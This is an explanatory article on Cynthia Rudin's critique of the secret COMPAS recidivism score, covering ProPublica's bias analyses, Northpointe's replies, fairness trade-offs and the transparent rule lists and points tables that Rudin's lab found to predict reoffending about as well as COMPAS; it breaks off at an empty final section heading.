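# Cynthia Rudin's case against COMPAS and for transparent recidivism models

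## What is COMPAS, and why did Rudin's lab take it up?

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist and statistician who directs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University. She and her collaborators argue that American courts do not need secret or complicated formulas to predict recidivism. Recidivism means committing a new offence within a set period, and studies measure it by arrests, charges or convictions. Their main target is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk and needs assessment. Its owner traded as Northpointe until 2017 and now trades as equivant. COMPAS became widely known in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica alleged that it was biased against black defendants. Northpointe denied this, and statisticians, criminologists and eventually Rudin's lab joined the dispute.

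The company developed COMPAS in the late 1990s and sells it to agencies at nearly every stage of criminal justice. A pretrial office may use it to advise on release, and a probation department may use it to decide whom to supervise closely. Michigan's corrections department has a manual, *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), for using COMPAS in the reports judges receive before sentencing.

### From questionnaire to score

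The full questionnaire has 137 items, which staff fill in from official records, an interview and the person's own answers. Besides crime, it covers schooling, money, housing, friends and boredom. Most of the items are not used to predict anything. When a January 2018 study described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items measure needs, such as help with work or drugs, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". An input can be a subscale, which combines a group of items into one number, so six inputs may still depend on a couple of dozen answers. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists 25 items for the general recidivism score and 28 for the violent one.

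For the violent score Northpointe published the form of the calculation. Staff enter the answers, the software combines some of them into subscales, and it then adds up five weighted terms:

$$\text{raw score} = -w_1\,(\text{age}) - w_2\,(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3\,(\text{history of violence}) + w_4\,(\text{vocation and education}) + w_5\,(\text{history of noncompliance})$$

Northpointe set each weight by how strongly that term was associated with later offences against the person in its own study data. It has kept the weights secret. The guide gives no equation for the general score and lists only its main factors: criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.

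Age strongly affects COMPAS scores. Northpointe's guide gives the example of a man of 51, first arrested at 33, whose history of violence puts him in the top tenth. His violent recidivism score is 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be 8.

Those final numbers are decile scores. The software compares the raw score with those of a norm group, a reference population that Northpointe has divided into ten roughly equal parts, and reports which part the person falls in. In the guide's composite norm group of 7,381 people, a general raw score just above −0.4 becomes a 5 and one just above 0.2 becomes an 8. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The agency picks the norm group (prison, jail, probation or a mixture, with men and women separate), so the same raw score can produce different deciles in different places. A 7 is therefore a rank,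 not a 70% chance of reoffending. Northpointe cautions that if the norm group is low-risk, people who are not especially risky can get high deciles.

The usual measure of how well such a ranking works is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the seven studies in Northpointe's guide, COMPAS had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74 on various outcomes. AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 are moderate to strong by the guide's standards.

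### Present use

Agencies still use COMPAS, including for decisions very different from bail. At the Metropolitan Detention Center in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, staff run it within 72 hours of admission on people who are still in custody, and use the result to help decide their custody level and housing. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft from the University of New Mexico, followed 40,170 bookings between April 2021 and December 2024 and measured misconduct inside the jail. About 14% of bookings involved at least one recorded infraction. Misconduct is the right outcome to measure for a tool used to assign cells, but the study leaves open how well COMPAS predicts arrests after release. Severson also notes that the weights are still proprietary.

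Wisconsin's prisons use a shorter revision, COMPAS-R. Under the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Initial Classification COMPAS Business Process* (2024), staff use its results to assign people to programmes, and generally complete a new assessment for anyone with one to five years left to serve who has no recent one. The vendor, equivant, sells COMPAS-R alongside the original and calls its scoring "point-additive, transparent" on the product page *Risk Needs Assessments*. Customers had asked for item weights that were clear and easy to explain, according to *Behind-the-Scenes*, equivant's post on how it built the revision. This is close to what Rudin has been asking for, although a vendor's description of a formula can't replace the formula itself.

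### ProPublica's two analyses

*Machine Bias*, which Angwin, Larson and colleagues published in ProPublica on 23 May 2016, begins with two arrests for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanours had picked up a child's bicycle, and a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery had shoplifted tools. COMPAS gave her a score of 8 and him a 3. Two years later, he was in prison for another theft and she had no new charges.

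ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the statistics behind the story. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4% were matched wrongly. For most of the analysis, the reporters defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some municipal offences. ProPublica put the records online, and most of the later argument about COMPAS, including Rudin's contribution, has used these Broward data.

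The first analysis compared errors by race. ProPublica took the 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up and counted anyone with a medium or high score, 5 or above, as flagged. For black and white defendants the counts were these:

| | Scored 1–4 | Scored 5–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

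Among black defendants who were not arrested again, 45% had scored 5 or more, compared with 23% among white defendants. This is the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were labeled high-risk. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders labeled low-risk, was higher for white defendants, at 48% compared with 28% for black defendants. Raising the cut-off, which some critics thought too low at 5, does not remove the disparity in false positives. When only scores of 8 to 10 were flagged, ProPublica found that black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high-risk.

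In its second analysis, ProPublica tested whether race was still associated with higher scores after accounting for other differences between defendants. It used a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants to model the odds of scoring 5 or more, based on race, age band, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. The coefficient for being black was 0.477, which ProPublica reported as black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score.

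A coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by about 1.6. The model's baseline defendant is a white man between 25 and 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later arrest. His predicted chance of a medium or high score is about 18%, while an otherwise identical black man's is about 26%, which is 45% higher. The same coefficient makes a smaller proportional difference for someone whose chance is already high. The matching regression for violent recidivism, on 4,020 people, gave a coefficient of 0.659 and a headline figure of 77%.

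The regression is the more serious of the two accusations because it suggests that COMPAS scores similar people differently by race. It is also the more fragile, because it isolates the effect of race only if the model correctly captures how COMPAS responds to everything else. Rudin's group later disputed that the model had done so for age.

### Northpointe's reply, and why both sides could be right

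Northpointe answered that a given score meant about the same risk for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own counts support this fairly well: among defendants who scored 5 or more, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. The two sides used the same data to answer different questions. ProPublica looked at how many of the people who did not reoffend had a high score, while Northpointe looked at how many of the people with a high score reoffended.

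Northpointe also complained that one of ProPublica's sampling choices had made COMPAS look less accurate than it was. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that a model that takes time into account can properly include people with less than two years of follow-up. This dispute was about overall accuracy, not the racial gap.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defined both criteria formally. Northpointe's criterion, predictive parity, requires that the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. ProPublica's comparison corresponds to what she called error rate balance, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. On the Broward data, she found that COMPAS roughly met predictive parity at the cut-offs in dispute but failed error rate balance across the whole range of cut-offs. She also proved that when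 reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool that meets predictive parity must fail error rate balance.

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend, and it misses 40% of reoffenders. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 300 of them. Since those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, the tool must flag 500 people in total, including 200 who do not reoffend. That is 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, only 300 people reoffend, and the tool flags 180 of them. It therefore flags 300 people in total, including 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first.

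Chouldechova's formula covers every such case:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Here *p* is the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends), *PPV* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *FPR* and *FNR* are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same *PPV* but different base rates, they must differ in *FPR*, *FNR* or both. In Broward County the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

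Suppose the false positive rate for black defendants were lowered to 23%, the rate for white defendants, while the share of flagged black defendants who reoffend stayed at 63%. Based on the counts in the table, the tool would then miss about 62% of black reoffenders, compared with the 28% that COMPAS missed.

A gap in error rates is expected when a score means the same thing for both groups but their base rates differ, so the gap alone does not show that the COMPAS formula is unfair, though this does not prove it fair either. The gap still matters to the people it disadvantages. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which a high score brings a longer penalty. She showed that, among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag in Broward County had meant 30 more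 days in custody, black defendants who were never arrested again would have served about six days more, on average, than their white counterparts. A false positive does much less harm where a high score brings help, such as a place on a programme. The base rates of 51% and 39% also count arrests, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, those rates partly reflect policing.

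### Rudin's route to COMPAS

Rudin came to this subject after working with the utility Con Edison, starting in 2007, to predict which parts of New York City's grid would fail. The data included barely readable trouble tickets, undocumented tables and cable records going back to the 1880s. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said she tried a black-box method first and called the result "a disaster" because it recommended repairs that made no sense. She switched to very simple models and showed them to the power engineers, who could spot errors in both the models and the records. After those corrections, she said, the simple models were much more accurate than the black boxes had been. This is her own recollection of a single project, but it helps explain her later work. She values readable models partly because people who know the subject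 can find mistakes in them and in the data.

In Rudin's usage, a model is a black box if it is too complicated for a person to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. The problem on the power grid was complexity, but with COMPAS it seems to be mostly secrecy, since a probation officer could work out a sum of five weighted terms on paper if Northpointe released the weights. An interpretable model has a form so constrained that people can see how it reaches each prediction, such as a short list of if-then rules or a table of points to add up. A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box in place and uses a second, simpler model or summary to account for its predictions. ProPublica's regression was in effect a post-hoc explanation, an outsider's model of what drives COMPAS scores, and it could be wrong about COMPAS in ways that nobody could check without the formula.

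Rudin's lab had been building small, open recidivism models before ProPublica published. The Broward data gave the lab COMPAS scores alongside ages, criminal histories and later arrests, which was enough to try to reconstruct the hidden formula and to compare simple models with it.

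## What did Rudin, Wang and Coker find when they tried to reconstruct COMPAS?

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out the COMPAS formula from the scores of people in Broward County, and reported the results in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They concluded that the scores depend on age in a way that contradicts Northpointe's description, and that ProPublica had therefore misjudged the role of race. Their evidence about age is good, but their evidence about criminal history and race is much weaker, mainly because they lacked most of the answers that go into a score.

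Other researchers had already fitted models to COMPAS scores using the data in ProPublica's files. Rudin and colleagues objected that this can mislead when so many questionnaire answers are missing. If young defendants are more often out of work, for example, the effect of unemployment will look like an effect of age in a model with no employment data. They tried instead to isolate one part of the formula at a time and subtract it from the scores. They added probation records from the county clerk to the 11,757 pretrial assessments that ProPublica had studied. The table lists the subscales they assumed each score depended on, and how many of the underlying questionnaire items they could calculate.

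| Subscale | Score it feeds | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |
| Vocation and education | Both | 0 of 12 |
| History of violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |

By this count, each score draws on up to 26 items besides the two ages. Rudin, Wang and Coker had 4 of the 26 for the general score and 11 for the violent one. Their list for the general score may also be incomplete, because Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* lists criminal associates among that score's main factors, and no subscale in the table covers them.

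### The lowest score at each age

Northpointe's formula for the violent score subtracts a weighted age and a weighted age at first arrest, then adds three weighted subscales. Take someone whose first arrest is the current one, so that both ages are the same number, and whose subscales are all at their minimum. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{raw score} = c - (w_1 + w_2)\times \text{age}$$

where *c* is whatever the minimum subscales contribute. Nobody of the same age can score lower, because a first arrest can't come later than the current one and the subscales can only add to the score. So if the data include such a person at most ages, a plot of scores against age should have a straight lower edge. The authors understood the general score to have the same form.

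They checked the condition where they could. At most ages, they found at least one person with no recorded criminal history whose first arrest was the current one. They could not check the answers about work, school and drugs, so they assumed that some of these people had also given the lowest-risk answers to those questions.

The lower edge turned out to be curved. For the general score, the authors approximated it with three straight segments:

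$$f(\text{age}) = \begin{cases} -0.056\times\text{age} - 0.181 & \text{up to about 33} \\ -0.033\times\text{age} - 0.961 & \text{from 33 to about 50} \\ -0.021\times\text{age} - 1.534 & \text{above 50} \end{cases}$$

This gives −1.30 at age 20, −2.28 at 40 and −2.79 at 60. The score falls by 0.98 over the first twenty years and by 0.51 over the next twenty, so it is not linear in age. These are large differences, given that only about 0.6 separates the bottom of decile 5 from the bottom of decile 8 in Northpointe's composite norm group. The curve for the violent score bends more sharply, falling by 0.205 a year up to about age 22 and by 0.026 a year after 48.

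The authors fitted the general curve to just 100 people and the violent one to 92, after removing a handful whose recorded ages looked wrong. A few well-chosen people can reveal a lot about COMPAS because its scores are computed by a program and should contain no noise apart from data errors. At many ages, several people on the lower edge had exactly the same raw score, up to six for the general score and seven for the violent one, which is hard to explain unless age alone determined their scores. The authors also considered whether the bend came from having more young people in the data, since a bigger group tends to contain more extreme scores. When they sampled at most 150 people of each age, the curve hardly changed.

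The curve can't separate the effect of current age from that of age at first arrest. The two ages are usually equal on the lower edge, so the bend could come from either or both. Rudin, Wang and Coker looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none, but they treated the whole curve as the effect of current age. If that is wrong, they subtracted too much from the scores of older people with early first arrests.

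Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in a commentary on the article. They called the published formula a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and wrote that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker answered, "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" They read the reply as a sign that COMPAS transforms age before weighting it, which would produce this kind of bend. In the passages they quote, Northpointe neither confirms this nor defends the straight line. Either way, a reader who took the published formula literally would misunderstand how COMPAS treats age.

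### Criminal history

After fitting the age curves, Rudin, Wang and Coker subtracted them from everyone's scores and tried to explain the remainder with criminal records. If prior arrests add to the general score, the lowest remainder should rise with the number of arrests, but they saw no clear rise. For the violent score, however, they found a clear lower bound when they plotted the remainder against the sum of the history-of-violence items. Subtracting that effect too barely changed how well machine-learning models could predict what was left, and the noncompliance items showed no visible effect. The researchers concluded that both scores seem to depend only weakly on criminal history.

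This would be strange for a recidivism score, and the data Rudin and colleagues used are a more likely explanation. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin's team had counted charges, and one arrest can bring several charges. Rudin's team reworked the analysis for the general score by treating all charges with the same date as one arrest. This produced a somewhat clearer lower edge, and they accepted that the effect of criminal history might be recoverable with cleaner records.

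The records showed other signs of trouble. The family violence item was zero for everyone in the data because the authors identified such offences by a single statute number, which never appeared. Yet one man they describe in the same article had a record of domestic battery by strangulation. It would be wrong to treat a weak effect measured with such records as a property of COMPAS itself.

### Race

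The bend in the age curve matters for race because ProPublica's regression sorted defendants into only three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The fitted curve for the general score falls by 0.87 between 25 and 45, but the regression treats everyone in that band as the same age. In the Broward data, the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages are in the middle band, but the curve is 0.34 higher at 27 than at 33. Because the regression doesn't adjust for this difference, some of it may appear as an effect of race.

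This criticism is sound, but it leaves open how much of ProPublica's race coefficient comes from age. Rudin, Wang and Coker repeated the regression on 5,759 people with the same three age bands and got a coefficient of 0.521, close to ProPublica's 0.477. They did not report a version with a finer age term, which would have shown how much of the coefficient remains. They wrote that such a correction could help with this issue but would miss the larger point about secrecy. Their 2018 preprint, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, wrongly described ProPublica's age term as linear, and the published version corrects this.

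Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each score and tested whether race helps to predict the remainder. They did not rerun the regression. They trained four kinds of model on age, age at first arrest and the criminal history items, once with race and once without. The figures below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a model's prediction errors in raw-score points.

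| Model | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Rudin, Wang and Coker saw little difference between the errors of models with and without race, and hypothesised that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are accounted for. But including race lowered the error in all eight comparisons, by about 2% to 3%. The tables give no margins of error, so some of that drop may be due to chance. It may also be real, and even a small drop in error can accompany a meaningful gap in scores between racial groups.

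Suppose that half the defendants are black, that their raw scores average 0.22 higher than those of other people with the same age and record, and that race is unrelated to the model's other inputs. Adding race to a linear model would then lower its error only from 0.573 to 0.562, the same change as in the first row of the table. In Northpointe's composite norm group, a gap of 0.22 corresponds to about one decile. The error changes little because the models already predict the remainder badly, so even a noticeable racial gap is small compared with everything else they miss.

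The missing subscales complicate this. Northpointe does not list race as an input, so any dependence on it has to come through other answers, most obviously the 22 items on work, education and drugs that Rudin, Wang and Coker did not have. Leaving these out should make race more useful to the models, because it can stand in for them. Race still added little, which supports the researchers' case. But nobody can tell from these data whether a remaining gap comes from the missing answers or from badly measured criminal records, which matters for whether the gap is fair.

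An accurate model without race shows only that COMPAS *could* work without depending on race except through age and criminal history, not that it does. Arguing that the dependence is weak requires knowing how heavily an equally accurate model could rely on race. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici took this approach in *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019). As Rudin and colleagues describe it, that study finds which models depend on race the most and the least, among all those of a given type that approximate COMPAS well. If even the least dependent model needed race, that would be good evidence that COMPAS depends on race. If the most dependent one barely used race, that would be good evidence that COMPAS doesn't depend on it, provided that COMPAS itself resembles one of the models considered. The comparison in the table concerns only the least a model could depend on race.

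Neither ProPublica nor Rudin's group established whether COMPAS scores depend on race beyond age and criminal history. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, had already concluded that ProPublica failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself. In the published abstract of their article, Rudin, Wang and Coker are similarly cautious, denying only that COMPAS "necessarily" depends on race beyond those two factors. Elsewhere in the article, they call heavy dependence unlikely and ProPublica's conclusions invalid, but they didn't have enough evidence for the first claim.

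### A rule that uses only age

Rudin, Wang and Coker also challenged ProPublica's comparison of error rates. They applied a simple rule that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone 24 or younger and no arrest for anyone older. The false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and the false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps arose because the black defendants in the data were younger on average.

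By ProPublica's standard, a rule based only on age is unfair. Its gaps are only about half as large as the 22 and 20 points ProPublica found for COMPAS, so the claim in the article's abstract that the age rule is "as 'unfair' as COMPAS" is too strong. Rudin, Wang and Coker suggest that age together with other features might account for the rest. The age rule does show that a racial gap in error rates can arise without a secret formula or questions about jobs or family.

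Rudin and colleagues also argue that ProPublica's two analyses undermine each other. They say that by controlling for age and criminal history in its regression, ProPublica implied that a score based only on those factors would be fair, so it shouldn't have compared error rates without the same controls. This doesn't quite follow, because a researcher can control for age to find out where a gap comes from and still think the gap harms people. The argument works better as a challenge to say openly whether it is fair to use age at all, which is easier to debate when the rule is one line long.

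### Long records and low scores

The article also lists 17 people whom COMPAS rated as low-risk for violence despite long or serious records. One had 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges and received a violent score of 1, the lowest possible. Another person with a score of 1 had seven earlier arrests, and their listed charges included 11 counts of robbery with a deadly weapon.

Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that low violent scores for people with long records should be impossible unless someone had entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. They reasoned that only the two ages can lower a violent score, and the age curve is nearly flat for older people, so nothing could cancel out a long record. But the curve is still far lower at 60 than at 20. By their own estimate, the difference for the violent score is about 2.1 raw points, which could offset a good deal of criminal history.

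Northpointe had described this pattern years earlier, with its example of the 51-year-old whose age and late first arrest kept his score at 3. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* calls such results "counterintuitive" and adds that these people also tend to have few problems with work or supervision. In the guide, Northpointe advises staff to examine these cases closely and consider overriding the score, and expects them to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of assessments. Northpointe also leaves the current offence out of both scores because it found that the offence does not help to predict violence in general. This is why a person in the Broward data facing a kidnapping charge and with no earlier charges scored 1.

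Some of the 17 may fit Northpointe's explanation. The article's list doesn't give their ages, and Rudin, Wang and Coker warn that the serious charges shown may include the current offence. Their case also conflicts with their earlier finding, because low scores for people with long records would be no surprise if COMPAS depended only weakly on criminal history. Still, someone ought to check when a person with 22 arrests gets the lowest possible score. Without the weights and the person's answers, Rudin, Wang and Coker could not tell whether the score was wrong.

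Rudin and colleagues found the opposite problem with one of the pairs of defendants that ProPublica had pictured. ProPublica listed three drunk-driving offences and a battery for a white man with a score of 1. In the county clerk's database, they found only two drunk-driving cases, both from the same day. His low score, which looked like favouritism, may have reflected a shorter record.

### What Northpointe has disclosed

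Jackson and Mendoza also criticised the article for stating that COMPAS relies on up to 137 variables, a figure equivant had also objected to in 2018. In their rejoinder, Rudin, Wang and Coker agreed that the violent score depends on at most 26 of them. They added that if a few facts predict as well as 26 items, the rest of the questionnaire may also be longer than necessary, and that some of its questions are very private, such as whether a person's mother was ever arrested.

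On secrecy, Jackson and Mendoza replied that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring processes. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the person being scored does not have this access. Northpointe had also described the model as logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables, which is a standard method that any statistician could apply. This puzzled Rudin and colleagues, who asked why a company would go to court to protect it.

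The rejoinder ends its reply to Northpointe by reporting that the company was "trying to make their model public under patent". A patent would have suited both sides, since it protects an invention in exchange for publishing it. It is unclear whether one ever appeared. Severson's 2026 study of the Bernalillo County jail still describes the weights as proprietary, six years after the rejoinder.

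## Do simple models predict reoffending as well as COMPAS?

COMPAS does not predict reoffending better than open models on the Broward data, which weakens Northpointe's case for secrecy. Short rule lists and points tables come close to its accuracy, and larger models that people can still read do slightly better. The margins are small, though, and the simple models had an advantage because researchers trained and tested them on data from the same county.

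### Scoring systems from prison records

Rudin's group began with older data unrelated to COMPAS. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) studied 33,796 people released in 1994 from prisons in 15 states. They tried to predict who would be arrested within three years, for any crime or for one of five specific types, such as drug offences. They used 48 yes-or-no inputs covering age, sex, criminal history and similar facts, but not race.

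Their method, SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), produces a scoring system, which adds a few whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. Each model could use at most eight inputs, worth between −10 and 10 points each. Designers of such tools have usually fitted a regression and then rounded its weights, which can make the model less accurate. SLIM searches the whole-number combinations directly for the one that makes the fewest errors, but this takes much more computing time.

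Zeng and colleagues compared SLIM with eight standard methods at many trade-offs between false positives and false negatives, because a sentencing tool needs few false positives while a screening tool needs to catch most reoffenders. SLIM was often as accurate as the best black-box methods, while the usual methods for building decision trees were less accurate. The records were poor, and fewer than 14% of prisoners had a valid entry for drug treatment. They also contained no COMPAS scores, so the study could not compare any of these methods with COMPAS.

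### A rule list for Broward County

ProPublica's data made the comparison with COMPAS possible. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented an algorithm called CORELS, on which Rudin also worked. It builds rule lists, short sequences of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. CORELS looks for the list *d* that minimises

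$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

where ℓ is the share of the training data that the list gets wrong, *K* is the number of rules and λ is a penalty for each rule. For Broward the penalty was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the predictions to earn its place.

There are too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS builds them from the top and keeps a record of the best complete list so far. Adding rules to the end of a list can't undo the mistakes made by its earlier rules, and can only increase the length penalty. So if those mistakes plus the penalty already exceed the best list's total, CORELS can discard every list that starts with the same rules. Once it has examined or discarded every list, it has proved that no better one exists. The proof covers only lists made from the candidate rules it was given, and only their performance on the training data.

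This is one of the lists it found for predicting a new arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and tested the lists on each part after training on the other nine. The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when scores of 5 or more counted as predictions of arrest. Accuracy varied by almost two points from one part to another, so the two were about equally accurate. None of eight other algorithms, including random forests (which average many decision trees), did better by a statistically significant margin. Even without sex as an input, CORELS found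 the same list in all ten rounds, with comparable accuracy.

None of these models is very accurate. Predicting no arrest for everybody would have been right for about 53% of the black and white defendants in ProPublica's table.

The rule list also had much the same racial pattern of errors as COMPAS. Besides the age difference between black and white defendants, Angelino and colleagues point to a difference in criminal records. Black defendants in the data had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

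Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, soon reached a similar result with a different method. Their linear model used only age and prior convictions and predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. They also asked 400 people recruited online to each read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and predict who would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*.

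Besides disputing the number of inputs, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had no external validation sample. This matters for CORELS too. Testing a model on people outside its training data guards against memorisation of individuals, but if those people come from the same county, the test gives little evidence of how the model would do elsewhere. COMPAS, by contrast, was an outside product when Broward County bought it.

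### Twelve tasks in two places

The most thorough comparison is *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020), by Wang, Han and colleagues, with Rudin as senior author. They used data from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six kinds of reoffending (general, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) over both six months and two years, which made twelve tasks in each place. The Kentucky data covered 250,778 people. In Broward they used just 1,954 of 11,757 records, because they kept only those for which they could also calculate scores on a second risk tool, the Arnold Public Safety Assessment.

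The Arnold tool is a useful comparison with COMPAS because it is public and widely used. Its score for new criminal activity runs from 0 to 13 points. A person gets three points for a case already pending at the time of the offence, two for being 22 or younger, two for an earlier sentence of incarceration, and up to six more for past convictions and missed court dates.

Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of interpretable model. The smallest, RiskSLIM, is a relative of SLIM that turns the total points into a probability. The most accurate was usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which draws a separate curve for the effect of each input, allows a few interactions between pairs, and adds everything up. A user can read every curve, but there may be dozens. These are the AUCs for general reoffending within two years:

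| Model | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not available |
| Arnold tool | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| EBM | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Best model classed as non-interpretable | 0.670 | 0.759 |

In Broward, the EBM was more accurate than COMPAS, but the points table was slightly less accurate. The claim that interpretable models beat COMPAS is therefore true of only some of them, and it rests on a small sample. The EBM's AUC was 0.033 higher than COMPAS's, but it typically varied by 0.027 between the five parts of the data used for testing. COMPAS's AUC of 0.631 is lower than in any of the seven studies in Northpointe's guide, which may be partly due to the sixth of the Broward records used here as well as to COMPAS itself. The results include no COMPAS figure for violent reoffending.

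For Broward, the best "non-interpretable" models in the bottom row were a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. Wang and colleagues put them in that class because such models can have too many terms to follow. The more complicated models, random forests and boosted trees, had AUCs of 0.658 and 0.655, a little below the EBM.

In Kentucky, by contrast, boosted trees had the highest AUC on all twelve tasks, and with so many records even small differences are probably real. The EBM was usually within 0.01 of them, a difference few courts would notice. But RiskSLIM was behind the boosted trees by 0.051 on general reoffending over two years and by 0.069 on misdemeanours over six months. So the lab's result holds up well for models that people can read with some effort, but less well for models short enough to fit on an index card.

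### Working a three-item score

The RiskSLIM model for Broward has just three items, worth one point each:

- the person is 31 or younger at the time of the current charge
- the person has at least four prior misdemeanour charges
- the person has had a charge within the last three years.

The total becomes a probability of a new charge within two years through the formula

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score} - 2)}}$$

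| Points | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 73.1% |

A man of 31 with one earlier charge, from last year, gets a point for his age and a point for the recent charge, so his estimated risk is 50%. If he were 32, it would be 26.9%. A person's risk doesn't really fall by almost half on a birthday, but a model this small can produce such jumps. It also puts everybody into one of four groups and can't rank people within a group, which limits its AUC, while COMPAS has ten deciles.

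Still, the defendant or his lawyer can check this score in a minute, and a judge can see what it leaves out. The Kentucky version is even simpler. It gives one point each for having at least two, three and five prior arrests and ignores everything else, including age, yet it came within 0.003 of the seven-factor Arnold tool. This was the only task where the Arnold tool beat RiskSLIM, among those for which Wang and colleagues reported both in Kentucky's two-year general comparison.

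RiskSLIM did better on the other three tasks where they could compare the two (violent reoffending over both periods, and general reoffending over six months).

### Moving a model to another place

Wang and colleagues also trained models on data from either Broward or Kentucky and tested them on data from the other. Accuracy fell in almost every case. For general reoffending over two years, the EBM's AUC in Broward was 0.663 when trained on Broward data and 0.612 when trained on Kentucky data. RiskSLIM's AUC fell from 0.622 to 0.568. They concluded that each place should train its own model and update it regularly.

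Age may be part of the reason. Reoffending was most common between ages 18 and 29 in Broward, but peaked in the early to mid 30s in Kentucky. Almost all the Broward points tables use age, but only two of the twelve Kentucky tables do. Some of the loss may also come from the different definitions of reoffending. In Kentucky, it meant a new charge that led to a conviction, whereas in Broward any new charge counted.

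Much of the simple models' success in Broward probably came from training on local data. When models trained on Kentucky data were tested on this task in Broward, all nine kinds had AUCs between 0.568 and 0.619, below COMPAS's 0.631. They were handicapped because they could use only the inputs that both datasets shared. Still, COMPAS did rather well for a tool that was also developed elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that Northpointe appears to have developed it for people on parole, while Broward used it before trial. Northpointe could also have trained COMPAS on local data, but that doesn't justify secrecy, because a county with its own records can train an open model more easily than it can retrain a secret one.

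### Fairness and the quality of the data

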